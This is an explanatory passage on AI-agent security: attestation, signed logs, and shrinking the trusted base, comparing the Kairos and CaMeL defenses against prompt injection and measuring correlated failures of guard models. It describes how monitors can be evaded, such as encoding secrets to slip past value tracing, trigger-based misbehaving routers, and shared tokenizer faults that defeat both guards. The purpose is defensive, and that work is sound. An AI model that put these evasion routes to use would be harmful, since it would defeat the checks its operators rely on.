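| Signing keys | A thief signs documents for an enclave that doesn't exist. |
| Published measurements | Somebody adds a harmful version to the approved list. |
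| Verifier | It checks the signature but not the measurements. |

The verifier is an easily overlooked part of the trusted computing base. AWS warns that an enclave started in debug mode produces an attestation document whose measurements are all zeros. A verifier that checked only the signature would accept it. If the shop supplies the verification page, the customer also has to trust the shop not to display a green tick when verification fails.

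Researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware in 2025, and Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat models, according to SecurityWeek. This exclusion matters most when the operator the customer wants to check keeps the machine in its own building. Evidence from a machine in a separate company's data center is stronger, if that company and the operator don't collude.

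Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. If a verifier requires all the results to agree, a forger has to defeat every maker's protection. But each machine holds the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any one machine could expose them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the chip maker from the TCB. They let a computer prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that these proofs are still far too slow and expensive for the largest models. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and AWS's Bedrock didn't offer attested model calls through their ordinary interfaces as of May 2026. The shop could attest its own guard and gate, but not a main model rented from one of these services.

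### Which failures attestation would reveal

| Failure | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered the guard's code. | Yes |
| Somebody reinstalled an old version with a known flaw. | Only if the verifier no longer accepts that version |
| An operator raised the threshold. | Only if the threshold is in the measured image or the signed data |
| A flag exempted an account, as at Anthropic. | Only if the signed data record whether the check ran |
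| The gate used the order total before discounts. | No, because the approved code contains the mistake |
| The guard judged a harmful reply to be safe. | No |
| The reply took a route that never reached the enclave. | Only if somebody notices that a document is missing |

The shop can partly fix the threshold and flag problems by having the enclave sign the threshold it used, the verdict, and whether it applied an exemption, along with the message and reply.

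A missing document is harder to deal with, because most customers will never ask for one. For refunds, the shop can also use attestation to block the other routes. It can set AWS's key management service to decrypt data only for an enclave with approved measurements. The shop could then run its gate and tool adapter in one enclave and store the payment credentials encrypted under a key restricted to that enclave. A forgotten test page couldn't issue refunds, because it couldn't decrypt the credentials.

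This works only if no unencrypted copy of the credentials remains. It also means the TCB includes anyone who can edit the key's access policy. The policy can require the measurement of one exact image, but staff must then update that measurement with every release. It can instead require the certificate that signed the image, which is more convenient but lets anyone with the signing key replace the gate.

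### Signed logs, test requests and on-site audits

A signed log needs no special hardware. Each entry includes a digest of the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every later digest. If the shop sends the latest digest to a regulator every day, the regulator can detect any later change to the earlier entries.

The log's accuracy depends on the software that writes it, because a program that skips the guard can still sign an entry recording that the guard ran. Outsiders also need a way to check the signatures. *Beyond Training* notes that Anthropic signs its models' reasoning and Google signs some tool calls, but these signatures let each provider recognize its own output and don't let third parties verify it.

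A regulator can also send test requests that the guard should block, without the shop's cooperation, but this works only if the shop can't recognize them as tests. Xie and colleagues point out that a dishonest router can behave normally until it sees a chosen keyword, tool or request count, so a limited set of tests may miss the misbehavior. As with the shop's own route tests, the regulator has to try every type of account, and a block doesn't prove that the promised guard was responsible.

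An on-site audit can cover things that neither method can, such as who is able to change the exemption list. It depends on the auditor's competence, independence and access, and on the operator not changing the system after the visit. Apple commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers for use. Such an examination supports the hardware evidence, but it can't show what happened to a particular customer's request.

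If the shop attests its gate, an auditor can also compare the payment company's records with the gate's signed documents, much as the shop compares its model provider's bill with the guard's log.

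## Making the trusted base smaller and what that costs

Attestation gives outsiders better evidence, but it adds parts to the trusted computing base (TCB). The shop can also make the TCB smaller, so there is less to check. Most reductions have a drawback, such as more refused requests or a new part the shop has to trust instead.

### Six options, in the order to try them

| Option | What it removes from the TCB | What it adds |
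|---|---|---|
| Drop a guarantee nobody needs | Every part that only this guarantee depends on | Nothing |
| Take authority away from the agent | The parts that keep the agent from misusing that authority | Work for staff, who handle what the agent no longer can |
| Move the check to a point that all actions must pass | Every program that could act without the check | The software that closes the other routes |
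| Let untrusted parts propose and a small part decide | The models and the code that prepares proposals | A parser for proposals and the records that the decision uses |
| Isolate what remains | Programs that shared a process or machine with the check | The isolation software |
| Add an independent second check | Any part whose failure the other check would catch | Another check to maintain, with its own wrong refusals |

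Dropping guarantees and removing authority require little or no new software. Suppose the shop has promised that no manipulative email reaches its agent. The refund limit doesn't depend on this promise, because the gate blocks any excessive refund, whatever the model proposes. If nothing else depends on it, the shop can drop it. The input classifier, with its weights, tokenizer and server, is then no longer part of the TCB, though the shop can keep running it to save staff time.

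Convenient features can also enlarge the TCB. In *Agent libOS*, turning on the bundled graphical interface adds the interface's whole software stack and its suppliers to the TCB, because the interface can access the operator's controls.

Reducing what code can do matters more than reducing how much of it there is. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that people run on their own computers. Some of these agents are deliberately written with little code, which makes them easier to audit but doesn't by itself isolate anything. All four agents tested enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so a fault in that code could also defeat the permissions.

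An untrusted model that proposes actions can still choose the wrong one among those permitted. The theorems in *PerMIT* hold even if the model is hostile, but they don't prevent it from mixing up values that the user typed. In the shop, a misbehaving model could refund the wrong order for a customer who has two, without exceeding the refund limit.

### How Kairos holds doubtful actions

A refund agent needs only one kind of action, so a small gate can check it. A coding agent runs arbitrary commands, which makes it much harder to find a point that every action must pass through. *Kairos*, published in October 2026, puts that point at the edge of a virtual machine.

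The agent runs inside the machine, unmodified. It can reach the user's working folder, the network and the user only through software on the host. A tool call, a typed command and a script that the agent wrote all arrive there as file operations or network requests, so the monitor doesn't need to know which tools the agent has. For each action that would have an effect outside, the monitor applies a written policy:

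1. If a rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or web address, came from a trusted source.
3. It also checks whether any sensitive data in the action may go to that destination.
4. If both checks pass, it releases the action. If either fails, it defers the action, which usually means holding it while the agent continues.

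For example, if a request carries only public data, the monitor releases it when the destination address appears in the user's task and defers it when the agent found the address in an email.

Kairos puts file changes in a separate layer that only the agent can see, leaving the real folder unchanged. If a network request would change something elsewhere, a proxy holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply. A request to fetch a web page can't be held this way because the agent needs the contents, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow it before sending it.

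Holding an action helps because its purpose may become clear only later. In the developers' example, a web guide leads the agent to install a script that runs whenever a programmer saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so Kairos holds the change. The script then runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks this, and the script never reaches the user's real folder.

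The deferred actions go to a decision-maker that the developers call the oracle. It could be a person, but in their tests it was a language model without tools. It reads the user's task, the policy, the history of actions and a statement of where each value came from. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend supporting a model's security decisions with this kind of deterministic information from outside the model. If the oracle's answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, Kairos refuses the action.

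### Confinement and authorization

Kairos guarantees confinement, which means that every outside effect passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. This holds whatever the oracle outputs, because the output only determines whether the monitor releases an action it already controls. The TCB for confinement is therefore the isolation software, the monitor and the host, without any language model.

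Confinement would still hold if the oracle released every attack, so users also need authorization, meaning that the monitor releases only permitted actions. The TCB for authorization includes the oracle because the oracle can approve an action that the written policy alone would not have released, much like a fraud classifier that can overrule the shop's gate. The developers measure authorization but don't guarantee it.

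The oracle can't override a rule that forbids an action, so an operator can keep the oracle out of the TCB for any restriction such a rule can express. A fixed limit on payments is a good candidate.

Authorization also depends on the agent's model. Kairos traces values by comparing text, ignoring capitalization and spaces, and assumes that the agent doesn't disguise them. If the agent encoded a secret before sending it, the monitor might not recognize the secret, and only confinement would still hold.

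### The price of refusing whatever is doubtful

The developers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in what the agent reads. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred action | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
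| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The developers ran each configuration once. The difference between 82.7% and 85.1% is about two of the 97 tasks and could easily be due to chance, but the fall to 42.7% is far too large for chance to explain.

In runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of actions by itself, but refusing the rest halved the number of completed tasks because a single refusal can make a task fail. If each action had an independent 17% chance of refusal, a task that needed four actions would avoid any refusals only 47% of the time (0.83⁴).

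The oracle released all but one of the actions it ruled on in those runs, so a program that approved everything would have done about as well. Its judgment mattered under attack, when it refused more than half of the actions it ruled on. Refusing all of those actions didn't measurably reduce successful attacks, so most of the attacks that succeeded probably passed the written policy without needing the oracle's approval.

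The delays were small, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them.

Results were worse on harder tests. With a different agent model and an attacker that could revise its text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1% with Kairos, compared with a published 55.5% without it. Completion fell most on tasks that had to continue past two or more held actions.

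### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, stopped nearly every attack in the AgentDojo test but completed fewer than half of the tasks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It doesn't read untrusted content.
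2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or web page, a "quarantined" model without tools reads the text and returns a value, such as an address.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

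A hostile email can change the value that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan. For rules about where data may go, the TCB contains the interpreter, the policies and the list of trusted tools, but neither model.

This design works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If a user writes "do what Anna asks in her email", the privileged model has to write the plan without access to her email. The Kairos paper leaves CaMeL out of its open-ended benchmark for this reason.

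Using two models also takes time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds. In its internal tests, reusing known plans and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary parsers for structured data cut delays by up to half.

The 38.0% may understate what CaMeL can do in practice. Kairos's developers ran the comparison themselves, and nobody was available to approve actions that CaMeL refused. The shop would also avoid CaMeL's main weakness, because handling a refund email takes the same few steps every time.

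### Whether the remaining base is small

A reference monitor has to be small enough to verify. *Kairos* assumes that its TCB is small enough but gives no line counts. The prototype uses Cloud Hypervisor to run the virtual machine, OverlayFS and FUSE to handle its files, and mitmproxy, a web proxy, to decrypt and hold network traffic. These run on a Linux host, whose kernel has millions of lines of code. The code that applies the policy may well be short, but it is a tiny share of the code that confinement depends on. The proxy is especially exposed because it parses whatever the agent and outside websites send.

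For secrecy, the list should also include the company that provides the agent's model. Kairos logs traffic to that company and lets it through, on the assumption that the company doesn't collude with an attacker.

AgentDojo didn't test most of these parts. Its tools are simulated objects in memory, so the developers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy, the tracing of values and the oracle all ran, but the agent never ran against the real boundary. The 2.7% is therefore evidence about Kairos's decisions, not about whether an agent could get around it. The adapter probably made those decisions easier, since it gave the monitor named tools with labeled arguments, while the real boundary shows only file operations and network requests. The delays of about two milliseconds come from separate measurements of the file system and proxy.

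*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar design on real commands. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and records its calls to the operating system. It uses these records to work out which data may have gone where, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. The paper proves, for example, that data labeled secret can't reach an outside server under its policy.

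They list their TCB explicitly, and it is fairly long. It contains the host's kernel, the tracing and file-system layers, the proxy, the code that interprets the traces, and the compiler, runtime and proof kernel of Lean, the language they used for the policy. When a language model tried to get past the first version, 40% of its attacks succeeded because of faults outside the proved part, including gaps in the tracing. After two rounds of fixes, none succeeded.

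On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could follow and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. These results are probably optimistic because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using benchmark runs. The results also exclude runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block entirely but can't follow in detail.

### When two checks fail together

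A second check protects against the first check's failure only if it doesn't fail in the same case. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this on 560 proposed agent actions that a guard should have blocked. The deterministic rules in the table look for patterns in an action's text.

| Pair of checks | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
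| One of these models and rules missing 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *P* is the share that both checks miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two language models, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added about as much as a third of an independent check. The model and the rules together were equivalent to about 2.1 independent checks.

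Those two language models came from the same vendor, but mixing vendors helped little. Pairs from the same vendor were worth 1.2 to 1.3 checks, and pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth 1.3 to 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company agree more often when both are wrong, and that more accurate models share more errors. Combining two highly accurate guard models may therefore help less than their separate scores suggest.

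Improving one component's score doesn't always improve a combination that includes it. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% under a strict count, but the added rules caught no additional cases that a group of three language models had missed.

The rules in these tests missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems, which the original rules didn't cover. The tests also didn't include attacks adapted to the checks, and someone who had read the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all. Yang concludes only that the tests detected no link between the rules' errors and the models', not that the two are independent.

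Shared software can make two otherwise different guards fail on the same input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another alphabet. If neither the input guard nor the output guard can parse it, multiplying their miss rates for English greatly underestimates how often both will miss.

Suppose the shop has two guards that each miss 5% of harmful replies. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.25%. Now suppose they share a tokenizer that drops the harmful part of 1% of these replies, so neither guard can catch them. Each guard then misses about 4.04% of the rest by itself. If *c* is the share lost to the common fault and *q* is each guard's miss rate on the rest, both guards miss

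*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*² = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 1.2%

This is nearly five times the figure for independent guards. Even if the models were perfect, the rate would still be 1%. An attacker who could trigger the tokenizer fault on purpose would get past both guards every time.

A shared server or vendor can have the same effect. If both guards run on one server, that server fails, and the surrounding code fails open, the shop has no guard. A vendor can change the model behind both guards without telling the shop. In Yang's tests, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one model with a different version from the one requested. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in the record of each call.

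### The refund agent before and after

Suppose the first version of the shop's system runs the agent, the gate and the tool adapter in one program. It can send refunds to any account on the customer's profile, and several other programs hold copies of its payment key. The shop wants to keep two promises about money. The refunds on an order must never total more than the customer paid, and they must go to an account belonging to that customer. It makes these changes:

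1. It allows refunds only to the original payment method and replaces the key with one that permits only refunds.
2. It stores the new key only with the gate and cancels the old one, so that every refund has to pass the gate.
3. It has the gate accept only a short typed record and look up everything else itself. The adapter pays exactly what the gate approved.
4. It moves the gate and the adapter to a virtual machine of their own.
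5. It confirms that the payment company refuses any refund larger than what remains of the original payment, and relies on this as a second check.

The table shows which parts could break either promise by themselves.

| Part | Before | After the first four changes | With the payment company's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software, its libraries and the action parser | In | Out | Out |
| Sender matching, customer profiles and staff who edit them | In | Out | Out |
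| Other programs with a payment key | In | Out | Out |
| Gate, tool adapter and refund policy | In | In | Out |
| Order database | In | In | Out |
| Operating system and compilers under the gate | In | In | Out |
| Hypervisor | Not used | In | Out |
| Payment company and people who can change its settings for the shop | In | In | In |

The first four changes hardly reduce the number of lines of trusted code, because the operating system and the database are so large and the new hypervisor adds code of its own. But they greatly reduce the number of programs and people that can break a promise. The main drawback is that customers whose cards have been canceled now need help from staff.

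The payment company's check has a larger effect. Even if someone replaced the gate with a program that approved everything, the company would return no more than it had collected, and only to whoever had paid. The shop can't inspect the company's software, but it already had to trust the company to move the money.

In the coupon mistake described earlier, the gate read a total of $60 although the customer had paid $45. This check would also catch that mistake, because the payment company has its own record of the $45. A second gate that read the same database field would have made the same mistake.

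The last column applies only if every refund goes through the payment company. If staff sometimes refund customers by bank transfer, the payment company has no record of those refunds and could allow a second refund on the same order. The gate and the order database would then be part of the TCB again.

The two promises also don't limit how much the shop refunds in total. A faulty gate could refund every order from the past year in full without breaking either of them. To prevent this, the shop could set a daily ceiling on refunds. If the gate enforces the ceiling, the gate is in the TCB for that guarantee.

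None of these changes shortens the list for harmful replies, which still includes the main model and the guard model. On Yang's figures, a second guard model might help only a third as much as an independent check. For false statements about refunds, a rule that compares any amount in a reply with the payment records would probably help more, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.
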